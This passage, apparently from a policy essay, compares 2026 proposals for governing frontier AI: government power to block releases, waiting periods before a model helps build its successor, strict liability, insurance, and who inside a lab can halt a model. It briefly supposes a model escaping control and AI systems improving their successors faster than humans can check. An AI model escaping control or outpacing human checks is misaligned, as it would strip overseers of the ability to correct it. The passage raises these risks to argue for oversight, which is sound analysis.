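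Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the risk had to be imminent. This condition could have made the government's power to stop a release useless against the most serious dangers. If evaluators thought a model had a 1% chance of escaping control within two years, the government would struggle to prove that the harm was imminent, and the release would go ahead. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to rewrite the bill.

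Senators have been working on a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let developers challenge its decisions in federal court. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether a developer could cite cost as a defense. The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

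OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's outline. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. If nobody could make the next model safe, the limit would stay in place, whatever that cost the industry. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström recommends. But Parekh points out that the proposal names no government role and no means of enforcement, so a developer that crossed the threshold anyway would face no penalty.

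The main objection to Amodei's outline is that it would favor large developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the outline "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company had designed rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

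Safety rules can burden small developers more than large ones. If audits and embedded evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, but a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 10%. American courts consider this effect when they ask whether a safety rule would leave a market to a few large firms. Congress could avoid most of the problem by covering only the most capable models, as Amodei proposes, or by paying for the tests itself. It shouldn't exempt a dangerous model just because its developer is small, since the developer's size doesn't protect the people at risk and a small company has less money to compensate them.

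In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive developers into a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. The November outline partly addresses this concern by giving the decision to the government. But a developer that helps write the law can still ask for a blocking power that the government could hardly ever use, as the October draft shows.

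Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the outline but criticises its underlying belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Someone who shares that confidence will expect an agency to block a model only occasionally, and only until the developer fixes it. If that confidence is mistaken, the agency would have to block every more capable model for years, and would face far more pressure to decide that the risks were acceptable.

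### Waiting periods and the call for pacing

Amodei's outline would also make developers wait before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that AI systems don't improve their successors faster than people can check them. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted only 14. The newspaper attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competition. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

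The length of the wait matters because it determines how long a new model can help develop the next one. If a developer finishes a stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days for that work, while a 90-day wait leaves only 30. The developer can still sell the new model during the wait, so waiting should cost much less than delaying a release. A company that won't accept a 90-day wait alone might readily accept one if its rivals had to do the same.

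A waiting period ends whether or not anyone has found the model safe. If no affordable precaution works, the developer can still start using the model for research after 90 days, with the danger unchanged. The rule helps only if someone uses the time to find a better safeguard or has the power to extend the wait.

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, was more cautious. It asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a given capability level.

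The letter asks for tools that governments would need before they could slow development in a way that each side can verify. The signatories' view matters because many of them would lose money if development slowed. But the letter does not set a limit on risk or ask for a pause, so it would not stop a developer from releasing an unsafe model it couldn't afford to fix. It also does not specify how much risk would justify using the tools.

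### Liability after the harm

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants developers to be liable for catastrophes their models cause, however careful they were. Its summary of a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, for which American law already imposes strict liability. The bill would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption to critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months.

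A developer could not defend itself by saying that a precaution was unaffordable, that no precaution existed, or that the model had acted on its own. If it published a model's weights, it would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that someone caused with the model or a modified copy. It also could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies. Amodei prefers the existing approach, under which a developer pays when it fails to take reasonable care, and would keep that liability alongside regulation.

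The bill contains no power to block a release, so a developer that couldn't make its model safe could still release it and risk having to pay damages. The institute expects this risk to make developers act before a disaster. That seems right for smaller catastrophes. If a model killed 200 people, damages of $14.2 million per death would total $2.8 billion, which a leading developer could pay and would want to avoid.

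The threat of liability is much weaker for larger harms, because of the insolvency problem that Ramakrishnan describes. In the original invented release, Precaution A costs $0.5 billion and saves lives worth $710 million. But for a developer with $200 billion, halving a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything is worth only $10 million, so it would do better financially to leave the precaution out.

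Insurance might narrow this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons why liability alone produces too little care, including companies' inability to pay, competition and the hope of a government bailout. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, suggests that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The insurer could inspect their safeguards, charge more for dangerous models and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones.

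If the law required insurance, an insurer's refusal to cover a developer would stop it much as a government order would. But an insurer owned by the developers might hesitate to refuse one of them. It also couldn't pay for a million deaths, which at $14.2 million each would cost $14.2 trillion. Its losses would be limited to its capital, so, like a developer, it would have reason to worry less about the largest disasters.

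### Who could stop a developer

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask who has the authority to stop a model, rather than how much risk is acceptable. At most laboratories, they write, outsiders can ask questions, issue warnings or publish criticism, but cannot stop anything. They want every developer to name the person in the company who can halt training or a release, and to explain whether that decision "would hold if competitors continued". They want the answer to include a date, a number that others can check, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop.

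They propose doing this in three stages. A developer would first publish these arrangements, including how long it takes to build a model and how long to check one. Later it would sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop it, and eventually a law would make the arrangement binding. For now they ask only for publication, because a company can do that without its rivals' agreement and without slowing down.

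In the first stage, a developer with an unsafe model and no affordable safeguard could still release it, but a named executive would have to approve the decision, and any objections would be recorded. This might change some decisions, since an executive may be reluctant to sign a record that the company knew of a catastrophic risk and went ahead to protect its revenue. The requirement would do less to restrain an executive who believed that a more careless rival would release a similar model anyway.

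A contract would be stronger, as long as the developer couldn't cancel it when it became inconvenient. The developer would have the most to gain from breaking the contract when stopping a model might bankrupt it. If the outsider depended on the developer for income, it would also lose a client by blocking a model. A public agency with the legal power to block models would avoid both problems, but it would still need a rule on whether the developer's survival should count.
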